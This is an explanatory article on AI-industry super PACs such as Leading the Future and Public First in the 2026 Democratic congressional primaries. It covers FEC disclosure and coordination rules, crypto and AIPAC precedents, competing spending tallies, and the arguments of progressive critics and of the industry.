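# AI industry super PACs in the Democratic primaries of 2026

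## How outside groups spend money in a Democratic primary

In 2026, artificial intelligence companies, executives and investors became some of the largest outside spenders in elections to the US Congress. They spent mostly on Democratic races, especially primaries. Moore (2026) reports in *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*, an article in The Nation, that groups with AI money had spent more than $52.8 million on House and Senate races by July 21, nearly three-quarters of it on the Democratic side. The cryptocurrency industry had spent more ($69.9 million), as had the super PACs around the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby ($57.6 million). Moore argues that all three were supporting centrists against progressives in race after race. But the AI money came mainly from two rival networks, which want opposite things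 from Congress and spent millions against each other in one Manhattan primary.

Most of this money moves through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they give nothing to candidates and don't coordinate their spending with them.

### From the donor to the ad

Federal law keeps gifts to candidates small. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave money to two Republican senators in October 2024, the most he could give each was $3,300, as Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, recounts for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Super PACs have no such ceiling. Individuals, corporations, labor unions and other political committees may give them any amount. The exclusions in the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* are foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered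 corporations. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects and publishes the reports on federal campaign money.)

Since committees may give to other committees, a donation can pass through several of them before it is spent. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, spends in Democratic races through an arm called Protect Progress. AIPAC's super PAC, the United Democracy Project (UDP), funded three committees in Illinois with names like Elect Chicago Women. The last committee in the chain buys the television time, digital ads, mail and text messages. If the message urges voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, and no campaign was involved in it, the purchase is an independent expenditure. The ad's required disclaimer names the committee but not its donors.

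The committee must then file two kinds of report with the FEC, one on its spending and one on all its finances, including its donors. The deadlines below come from the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, *2026 Quarterly reports* and *2026 Monthly reports*. A PAC may choose to file monthly or quarterly.

| Report | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour report | Independent expenditures that add up to $10,000 or more, through the 20th day before the election | End of the second day after the ad appears |
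| 24-hour report | Independent expenditures that add up to $1,000 or more, after the 20th day and until 24 hours before the election | End of the next day |
| Monthly report | Money received and spent in the previous month | 20th of the month |
| Quarterly report | Money received and spent in the quarter | 15th of the month after the quarter ends (January 31 for the last quarter) |
| Pre-primary report, for quarterly filers active in the race | Activity not yet reported | 12 days before the primary |

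The public learns what a group spends within a day or two, but may wait weeks to learn who funded it. North Carolina, for example, held its primary on March 3, 2026. If a donor gave $1 million on February 1 to a super PAC already advertising there, the group would have had to disclose the gift by February 19 if it filed quarterly, but could have waited until March 20, more than two weeks after the vote, if it filed monthly. A super PAC that starts late enough can avoid naming its donors before the vote on either schedule, because its first donor report isn't due until after election day. Campaign professionals call such a group a pop-up super PAC.

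A donor who wants to stay out of the reports altogether can give to a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named for a section of the tax code. It may engage in politics within limits and need not publish its donors. If it buys election ads itself, it reports the spending to the FEC. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the original source of the money "is not necessarily disclosed", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The crypto industry has several such nonprofits. White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms* describes one, the Cedar Innovation Foundation, which shares a spokesman with Fairshake. Political money whose source is not disclosed is called dark money, and Massoglia put dark-money groups' spending at a record $1.9 billion in the 2024 election.

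### Coordination

An expenditure is not independent if the group makes it in cooperation or consultation with a candidate or a party, or at their request or suggestion. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test, and an ad must meet all three parts to count as coordinated. First, someone other than the campaign must pay for the ad. Second, its content must bear on the election, for example by naming a House candidate, in that candidate's district, within 90 days of the primary. Third, the payer and the campaign must have dealt with each other in one of several listed ways. These include a candidate requesting the ad, the campaign passing on plans or needs that shape it, and the payer using a consultant who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and brings knowledge of its plans to the ad. The two sides need no formal agreement. An ad that meets the whole test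 is a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

The exemptions are broad. Using material from a public source, including any open website, generally does not count as coordination, so a campaign can post its preferred themes online for a friendly super PAC to find. The same consulting firm can work for both if it keeps the two teams apart under a written policy. The FEC has also let candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, objects to this and several other exemptions in *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025). On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) stressed that super PACs and 501(c)(4)s still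 may not coordinate with candidates or parties.

This definition allows super PACs to work with one another. An AI group and a crypto group could lawfully plan a joint campaign for the same candidate, as long as neither planned it with the candidate or the party. If groups did spend in "lockstep" in 2026, that would not in itself be an offense.

If a group broke the coordination rules, the FEC could not penalize it during the primaries. The commission needs four members to act and had had fewer since May 1, 2025, according to its court filing, *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). It still published reports, but it could not issue fines, conduct audits or write rules. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* reported 195 pending enforcement cases after the primaries had begun. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee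 did not send two nominees to the full chamber until December 1, 2026, a month after the general election.

### The two rulings of 2010

Super PACs exist because of two court decisions about nine weeks apart. The Supreme Court decided the first, Citizens United v. FEC, on January 21, 2010. A nonprofit corporation had wanted to distribute a film about Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential primaries, but federal law barred corporations and unions from spending their general funds on such electioneering. The Court struck down the ban on corporate spending, reasoning that government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption and that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". It kept the disclosure rules and left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates (FEC, 2010).

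That decision concerned spending, and federal law still limited an individual's gifts to a political committee to $5,000 a year. A group of donors could therefore spend freely but could not easily raise much to spend. On March 26, in SpeechNow.org v. FEC, the federal appeals court in Washington removed that limit for groups that only spend independently. The judges held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to a group that does nothing else cannot corrupt either, so the government has no ground for limiting them. The court upheld the requirements to register and to report donors (FEC, 2010). The reporting gaps described above matter because they weaken the disclosure that was meant to accompany unlimited money.

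Critics such as the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig dispute the step from unlimited spending to unlimited giving. Lessig argues that a donor and a candidate can strike a corrupt deal over a gift to a super PAC even if the super PAC never speaks to the candidate. He helped bring about a 2024 Maine ballot measure that caps gifts to super PACs at $5,000, aiming to get the question to the Supreme Court. Lawyers for the PACs that sued reply that the justices have already settled it, citing a line in the June 2026 ruling on party spending about outside groups' right "to receive and spend unlimited money". *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine's ongoing legal battle* (Davis, 2026) sets out both positions. A district court sided with the PACs in 2025, and an appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026, according to *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine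 limits on super PACs* (Miller, 2026). SpeechNow's rule against limits on gifts to super PACs still applied in the 2026 congressional primaries.

### Why the primary, and why outsiders

Many House districts lean so far toward one party that its primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. New Jersey's 11th district was not among the safest, but when eleven Democrats competed in its February 2026 primary, The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, expected the winner to take the April special election easily. Analilia Mejia, a progressive organizer, won the primary and now holds the seat. In a field that crowded, a candidate can win with far less than half the vote, and few people vote in primaries. Representative Valerie Foushee kept her North Carolina nomination in March by 1,171 votes. A few million dollars of advertising could plausibly sway that many people in a primary, but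 is much less likely to do so in a general election, where most voters follow their party.

The parties' own organizations mostly stay out of primaries. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* reports that only the two parties' main super PACs can match the largest interest groups, and that both save their money for battleground districts in the fall. The Democrats' official House campaign committee had entered only a few primaries, to protect its chosen candidates from what it said was Republican meddling. A candidate attacked by a super PAC therefore has to pay for a response with small contributions or money from another outside group. Before the June primaries, Axios found that eight of the 12 biggest outside spenders in House primaries belonged to the crypto, AI or pro-Israel camps.

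### Two precedents

AIPAC came first, with major investments in party primaries beginning in 2022. Justice Democrats, a group that recruits left-wing challengers, had won a handful of seats in 2018 and 2020 by running against established Democrats in safe districts. The American Prospect traces AIPAC's strategy to a 2022 race for an open seat in Ohio, where pro-Israel and crypto money helped hold off the left. In 2024 AIPAC's super PAC, UDP, targeted sitting members. Representatives Cori Bush of Missouri and Jamaal Bowman of New York both lost to more moderate challengers, in two races that drew $30 million in spending from all outside groups, including AIPAC. The method had already failed against Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, another progressive.

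The crypto industry spent modestly on the 2022 elections and returned in 2024 with about $130 million. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The industry spent $40 million to elect his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, and Brown lost. That was a general election, but incumbents facing primaries could also conclude that the industry might spend heavily to defeat them. The industry also spent $10 million each to support two Democrats running for the Senate, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. By The American Prospect's count, crypto's major PAC spent heavily in 48 races, and its candidate won 47 of them.

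That record is weaker evidence of the money's power than it seems, because Fairshake often backed incumbents who were likely to win anyway, as Moore observes. White notes that it largely stayed out of the 2024 Massachusetts Senate race between Elizabeth Warren and a pro-crypto Republican. She suspects that it expected the Republican to lose and wanted to keep looking strong. A group that picks its races this way will have a high win rate whether or not its ads change any votes. Still, looking strong may be enough to influence how members of Congress vote on crypto bills.

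### The model the AI groups took over

Together, the two campaigns show a method. A group first builds a fund too large to overlook and makes its size known. Fairshake, for example, had raised $193 million for 2026 before the primaries began. The group then spends heavily against a few critics, so that others take note, and supports friends in both parties, so that it has allies whoever wins. White adds an element specific to regulated industries, which is to concentrate on the legislators who will write the rules.

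The ads are usually about something other than the group's own cause. In New Jersey's 11th district, UDP spent nearly $2.3 million on television against Tom Malinowski, a former congressman who had said that military aid to Israel should come with some conditions. One ad attacked him over a 2019 vote on money for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and another over stock trades he had failed to disclose. Crypto and AI groups also run ads on other subjects, because hardly anyone chooses a member of Congress based on crypto regulation. They tell Democratic voters that a candidate will stand up to President Trump, while the AI groups tell Republican voters that Trump has endorsed their candidate.

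Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the AI donors as drawing on crypto's success in 2024, and some of the same people are involved in both efforts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funds both the crypto super PAC Fairshake and the largest AI super PAC, and Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's lead spokesman, also helps run the AI group.

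AI companies' stake was mainly in who would write the rules for AI. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and states had begun to pass their own, including a New York safety law for AI developers. The companies most opposed to state laws want preemption, meaning a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Republicans attached a moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. It would have blocked state laws against discrimination by AI systems, laws protecting minors from manipulation and laws requiring companies to tell consumers more. All but one senator voted to remove the moratorium, but its backers promised another attempt and the Trump administration kept pressing for one. In July 2026 Moore expected the fight to be left to the next Congress, which these primaries would help choose.

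Investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future in 2025 as a network of super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. It seeks federal preemption of state AI laws and works in Democratic races through an arm called Think Big. Public First, a rival network backed by the AI company Anthropic, formed to support candidates who favor AI regulation. It pledged $50 million to that effort and spends in Democratic races through Jobs and Democracy PAC.

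## The progressives' case against the spending

Progressives say that a few industries with business before Congress are picking the nominees of a party whose voters distrust those industries, and are hiding their aims. Moore, a cofounder of Sludge, a newsroom that covers money in politics, makes this case most fully in a July 21, 2026, article in The Nation, a left-wing magazine. The Working Families Party (WFP), a small party that mostly backs progressives in Democratic primaries, Justice Democrats, and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen make similar arguments.

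All three interests needed Democratic votes. The crypto industry's main bill, the Clarity Act, would put most digital tokens under the more lenient of two federal regulators. Moore notes that even if every Republican senator supported the bill, it needed at least seven Democrats or independents to overcome a filibuster. A law preempting state AI rules would also need Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster. AIPAC wants military aid to Israel to continue without conditions, and a growing number of Democrats were voting to restrict it, as Moore (2026) reports in *AIPAC Tops $100 Million in Election Spending for Second Straight Cycle*.

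The progressives say this explains why the money goes into primaries in safe Democratic districts. In *AI Is the New AIPAC*, Andrabi (2026), the communications director of Justice Democrats, describes the lobbies as "electing the weakest Democrats in the bluest seats".

### Five claims

The complaint combines five claims, and some could be true while others are false:

1. The groups are spending sums without precedent.
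2. The AI, crypto and AIPAC groups are aligned.
3. Their target is progressives.
4. They hide their agenda from voters.
5. Their money changes outcomes.

Moore bases the second claim on particular races. In Illinois's 8th district, for example, AIPAC-tied, AI and crypto groups all supported Melissa Bean, a centrist former congresswoman. Junaid Ahmed, whom Justice Democrats had endorsed, lost by about five points. Andrabi goes further and treats the three kinds of groups as a single problem. He argues that many of the same billionaires fund the crypto and AI groups, and that both industries need data centers that raise electricity bills and strain the nearby water supply.

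Andrabi includes Anthropic in his criticism, although the network it backs favors stronger AI rules. His example is North Carolina's 4th district, where that network supported Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, a county commissioner who wanted to halt construction of new data centers. In his view, the AI companies all oppose candidates who promise to take them on, while each tries to appear to be the good one. He judges who is tough on AI mainly by their position on data centers. A voter who cares more about safety rules for AI developers, or about the right of states to pass them, might rank the same candidates differently.

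The third claim is about intent. Justice Democrats, on its donation page *Support the 2026 Slate!* (2026), describes its candidates' opponents as "bought by AIPAC, Crypto, and other corporate Super PACs". The Working Families Party (2026) says that such groups are spending tens of millions of dollars on single races "to stop the WFP's momentum".

Public Citizen sees a different motive. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) uses "corporate supremacist" for groups that put their business backers' interests above either party and any candidate. Its examples are Fairshake, Leading the Future and Win for America (funded by online betting companies). If this is right, such a group would oppose any candidate who threatened its industry, even a centrist, and would support a progressive who left the industry alone. Progressives would then attract attacks because they more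 often want to regulate.

Moore cites the off-topic ads and the pop-up super PACs as evidence of a hidden agenda. Ravi Mangla, the WFP's press secretary, told him, "When voters learn where the money is coming from, the attacks tend to backfire."

Progressives say both that the money defeats their candidates and that their candidates win in spite of it. In a statement quoted by The Intercept (2025), Andrabi blamed AIPAC's "outsized spending" for the defeats of Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman in 2024. In 2026 the WFP advertised that 19 of its candidates had won competitive congressional primaries in spite of the money, and Mangla told Moore that many of AIPAC's and crypto's candidates were falling short. These claims can both be true if the money tips close races and fails in others, and Moore writes only that it "helped" centrists win. The money might also influence politicians who never face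 an attack ad. Maurice Mitchell, the WFP's national director, told NOTUS that a number of politicians were "clearly captured by that robot lobby".

Some of the critics oppose all super PACs, while others object only to whose money funds them. Public Citizen supports a bill to abolish super PACs and, ultimately, a constitutional amendment to overturn Citizens United. Representative Analilia Mejia of New Jersey, by contrast, launched her own super PAC in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it will support only candidates who refuse corporate PAC money and want to ban members of Congress from trading stocks.

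### Whether the sums are unprecedented

Moore counted just over $180 million in independent expenditures by the three interests up to July 21, in both parties' races. The crypto groups spent more than half of their $69.9 million on Democratic races, the AI groups about $39 million of their $52.8 million, and the AIPAC-tied groups the vast majority of their $57.6 million. Axios reported that UDP also spent against Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican. Those shares imply that roughly $120 million went into Democratic races, nearly all of it for primaries, since the general election campaign had barely begun.

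Set against earlier cycles, the three interests look quite different from one another.

By late July 2026, all the crypto groups together had spent about half as much as Fairshake alone spent in 2024. Moore (2026), in *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*, puts Fairshake's 2024 spending at more than $133 million. Duong (2026), a researcher at the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, puts it at $131 million across 71 races. However, at least $60 million of the 2024 money went to three Senate general elections, in Ohio, Michigan and Arizona, so the share going to primaries may well have risen. Crypto's spending in 2022 is hard to total because Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX, gave openly to candidates and super PACs in that period but later admitted that he had probably also given tens of millions of dollars to Republicans through dark-money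 channels (Fortune, 2024).

AIPAC's spending on ads and other messages to voters reached a new high in 2026. UDP spent $26 million in 2022 and $37 million in 2024, according to OpenSecrets figures that the public broadcaster KQED reported. Moore's figure of $57.6 million for 2026 covers UDP, an allied group called Democratic Majority for Israel and three Illinois committees that UDP funded. It excludes money that UDP and its ally passed to other groups, as well as spending in the last two weeks of Michigan's Senate primary, AIPAC's most expensive race ever.

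Spending in 2026 looks less exceptional when everything from AIPAC's regular PAC and UDP is counted, including donations to candidates. Moore put that total at $104.3 million by August 3, and the same two committees had also passed $100 million in the 2024 cycle. Still, the election was three months away, and UDP had held another $80 million at the end of June. AIPAC began donating directly to federal candidates only in January 2022. That year The Nation's *AIPAC's Dangerous New Antidemocratic Project* called $18 million from AIPAC and its allies "an unprecedented amount for primaries".

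The AI super PACs had no real predecessor, since until 2025 the industry's political money came mostly from executives' personal donations and ordinary corporate PACs. By the November election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million, a large sum for a first cycle but well below what Fairshake spent in 2024.

Moore's claim is reasonably accurate for the three interests combined. Fairshake and UDP, which made up most of the comparable spending in 2024, together spent about $170 million in that entire cycle. The crypto, AI and AIPAC-tied groups passed that sum in July 2026, before the general election.

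His further claim, that these groups spent the most of any in the cycle, partly reflects its timing. In July, the parties' main super PACs, which were the four biggest outside spenders in the 2022 midterms, had yet to spend most of their money. The cycle was also the most expensive on record. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) cites more than $16 billion raised and more than $4 billion spent on ads in House and Senate races. The $180 million is small by comparison, but it was a larger share of the spending in the primaries, where most of it went.

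Public Citizen's evidence is about corporations in general. Claypool added up for-profit companies' gifts of $5,000 or more to super PACs and found $184 million in the 2022 cycle, $461 million in 2024 and $517 million in the first 15 months of the 2026 cycle. An August update, *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*, raised the last figure to $646 million, which is 40% above the 2024 total and more than a third of everything companies had given since Citizens United.

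These totals show a steep rise in corporate giving, but they are a poor guide to spending in Democratic primaries. In the June report, the largest recipient was MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, with $120.6 million from companies. Technology and AI companies had given $60 million by then, about an eighth of the corporate total, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz to Leading the Future. Claypool's method also excludes gifts from individuals, such as the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future. It misses almost all of Anthropic's support for the Public First network, which went to a 501(c)(4).

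### Counting the AI money

Published totals for the AI groups range from $43.3 million to $79 million, mostly because they differ in date and in which groups they include.

The lowest total for the Public First network, $16.6 million, comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, and appears in an NPR story, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). NPR updated the story on July 14, but much of the text dates from the week of New York's June 23 primary, so the tally probably misses late filings from that race. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of the researcher Molly White's tracker Tech Influence Watch, put the network's total at $20.8 million by early July. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had already counted more than $50 million in late June, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

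*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Tech Influence Watch had recorded $55.5 million by mid-August. Business Insider's figure for late July was higher, at $65 million, so it presumably covers more groups or more kinds of spending.

The October figure is lower than the $79 million only because it covers less spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an article in The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), counts only what the two main networks spent on the primaries. By late October, they had spent another $8.5 million on the general election, about a sixth as much. The $79 million, from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), covers the full cycle and includes other groups, such as a super PAC that promotes data centers.

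| Date in 2026 | Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | Transformer, in Rogelberg | Over $50 million | Super PACs for lighter AI rules ($22 million) and for stronger ones (nearly $28 million) |
| July 14 | OpenSecrets, in WYSU | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races, probably without some late June filings |
| July 21 | Moore | $52.8 million | Both rival networks and a smaller super PAC, You Can Push Back |
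| Late July | Business Insider | $65 million | Apparently a wider set of groups or spending |
| Mid-August | Tech Influence Watch, in Jenkins | $55.5 million | AI-focused super PACs in federal races |
| Late October | Sledge | $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only |
| November 4 | Tech Influence Watch, in Sataua | $79 million | All AI super PACs over the full cycle, in 68 House and Senate seats |

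Tech Influence Watch's spending figures cover independent expenditures that super PACs report to the FEC, as Citation Needed's *Elections* explains. They omit lobbying, direct contributions to candidates, and spending on state elections, for which Jenkins reports more than $20 million in additional AI money, mostly from Meta and Google.

Some of the largest figures cited are for money raised or promised rather than spent. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) puts the two main networks' fundraising at more than $200 million, based on the groups' own statements, and their spending by the end of June at $44 million or more. Jenkins describes Leading the Future as a $140 million network, but its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million by early July.

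According to Tech Influence Watch, Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million by early July, including $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing them. Public First had spent $20.8 million, including $15.6 million supporting Democrats. Together, the two networks had spent about $31 million in Democratic races, or two-thirds of their total. Moore gives a higher share partly because he includes You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million in the New York race. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, founded that super PAC.

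That race distorts the AI total. Public First supported Alex Bores and Leading the Future opposed him, and together the two networks spent $21.3 million. They had spent less than $10 million combined on all other Democratic races by early July. Moore's $52.8 million is a fair measure of how much AI donors were spending, but much of it paid for ads on opposing sides. In most other Democratic primaries, a progressive was likely to face far more money from AIPAC-tied and crypto groups than from AI groups.

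## The case made by Leading the Future and by moderate Democrats

Leading the Future's leaders argue that AI will create jobs and improve medicine and education, that the US is competing with China to lead in it, and that a growing number of state laws could make the US lose its lead. They want Congress to set one national standard, and they spend money to support candidates who agree. Moderate Democrats and AIPAC's defenders argue separately that backing mainstream candidates is ordinary politics and that progressives have outside money too.

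### One national standard

The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge, as Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Companies generally release the same AI model nationwide, so they would have to comply with every state's rules. The strictest large state could set the rules for everyone, including people who have no vote there. A federal law would give companies one set of duties and leave the trade-offs to Congress, which the whole country elects.

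Josh Vlasto, who leads the network with Zac Moffatt, frames the issue as competition with China. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes him listing the questions that AI raises about children, privacy, intellectual property and jobs, and asking whether Americans would rather have the United States or China in control of the answers. Vlasto also told CNBC that Congress should act urgently because these were "still the early innings of the technology". His argument assumes that state laws would slow American companies enough to matter in a race with China, but he does not estimate the slowdown in these statements.

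Vlasto denies that the network opposes state AI laws in principle. He cites the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for AI developers. Before it took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the weaker version but spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had pushed for the stronger one. The two positions are consistent if the network objects only to strict or conflicting state rules.

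The network has said much less about what the national rules should contain. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that it and its affiliates had "never presented concrete details" of the standard they want. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, two of the names most closely tied to the network, had earlier supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". The case for uniform rules is much weaker if state laws are blocked before a federal law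 passes, or if none ever does.

### Who organized first

Moffatt and Vlasto also say their opponents had a head start. At the launch, they told The Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was already trying to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and they called their own network "the counterforce".

The industry usually means effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members have long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion network of groups with donors from the movement. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

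Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a leading funder in that circle. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, ties to effective altruism put the organization "years ahead of the curve" on AI safety. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, complains in *The $43 Billion Machine* that fellowships funded by Coefficient have placed people in Senate offices and several federal departments.

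So the advocates of regulation did organize first in research, advocacy and staffing, but not in elections. Leading the Future was the first big AI super PAC, and Public First launched months later to counter it, as Sledge notes. Sacks's further claim that someone manufactured the public's distrust is also hard to reconcile with how widespread that distrust is. Weigel cites a November 2025 poll in which only 17% of Americans wanted to see greater use of AI in everyday life. The critics he quotes include a fellow at the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, neither of whom belongs to the effective altruism movement.

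Nathan Leamer, who heads the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, extends the charge to the publication Transformer. In a statement printed in its article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*, he said that Open Philanthropy and similar organizations had funded or employed the publication and its staff. That is a reason to read Transformer's commentary on the network with some caution, but its figures come largely from FEC filings and from advertising data that Google and Meta publish.

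### The network and its donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with one leader from each party. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. The launch release, which appears in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states where the network would work.

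The main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes much of it on. By the end of June 2026 it had sent $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission, its arm for Republican races, and $3 million to a state committee in Florida. According to Citation Needed, the network added Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, in October 2026, and that group spent $2.5 million.

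The public knows less about Build American AI than about any other part of the network. It is a 501(c)(4) that runs ads about AI policy in Congress and the states. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026. By the end of 2025 the main super PAC had given it $500,000, according to Transformer, or $5 million, according to NOTUS. Neither sum would cover the planned spending, so the nonprofit presumably had other donors. It claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, but Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, some of which appealed to them to help the US "beat China". Those who signed up may well agree with that appeal, but giving contact details in response to an ad is weak evidence of a grassroots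 movement.

Four people supplied nearly all the money that the network's super PACs have disclosed. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million between them in early 2026. In total, the four gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed lists for the whole cycle. Public Citizen's study of corporate giving treats Andreessen and Horowitz's combined $50 million as their firm's money. Other donors include the investor Ron Conway, who gave Think Big $500,000, and a company of Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the data firm Palantir, which gave American Mission $250,000. The AI search company Perplexity is also a backer.

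The network's own fundraising totals are much higher than those in its FEC filings.

| Date | Raised, by the network's own account | Raised, in FEC filings | In hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over $100 million "committed" | None yet | Not reported |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | $50.8 million | $49.6 million in filings; $70 million by its own account |
| End of March 2026 | Over $140 million | About $75 million | $51 million (main super PAC only) |
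| End of June 2026 | No new figure | $75.8 million | $31.5 million (main super PAC only) |
| October 2026 | No new figure | $80.8 million | $34 million across the network |

The filings for the end of 2025 come from Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The cash figures for March and June come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The October figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis.

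Part of the gap is money that went to nonprofits and state committees, which do not report to the FEC in the same way. Another part was probably pledges. Benzinga reported that the network said it had raised $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, but its main super PAC alone took in $25 million in those months, so the earlier total must have included some money that had not yet arrived. After the first quarter, large gifts to the main super PAC nearly stopped. It reported no new donations between July and September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

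### How it chooses candidates

Moffatt and Vlasto say that they judge candidates by their "commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI". Build American AI sends candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, much as an advocacy group created by the crypto exchange Coinbase had graded them on crypto. The network spends in both parties' races. By early July it had spent about $9.5 million in Republican races, somewhat more than it had spent supporting Democrats. Nearly all its spending against Democrats went to oppose Bores. The network's leaders said his bill would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

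The first candidate Leading the Future supported was a Republican, Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC and was running for an open seat in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission spent about $372,000 to air an ad for him. He won the nomination.

The first Democrats to get large sums were running in Illinois in March 2026. Through Think Big, the network spent $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman running in the 2nd district, and $1.14 million on Melissa Bean in the 8th. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a super PAC that opposes the network, compiled these figures from FEC data. Bean won and Jackson lost. In May the network endorsed Representatives Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Axios noted that all three had said AI needs regulation, for reasons including privacy, jobs and the environment.

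That fits both the network's claim that it supports Democrats who want rules, so long as the rules are national, and a simpler strategy of building goodwill with people who are likely to be in Congress anyway. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed in the two parties had won their primaries. Two had not yet had theirs, and Jackson was the only one who had lost, according to CNBC. The network made its first general-election endorsements of Democrats in September, but by October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, most of them in safe seats.

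### OpenAI's distance, and Meta's separate effort

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, OpenAI says that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor sees into its operations. The company says that it has no PAC of its own and has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

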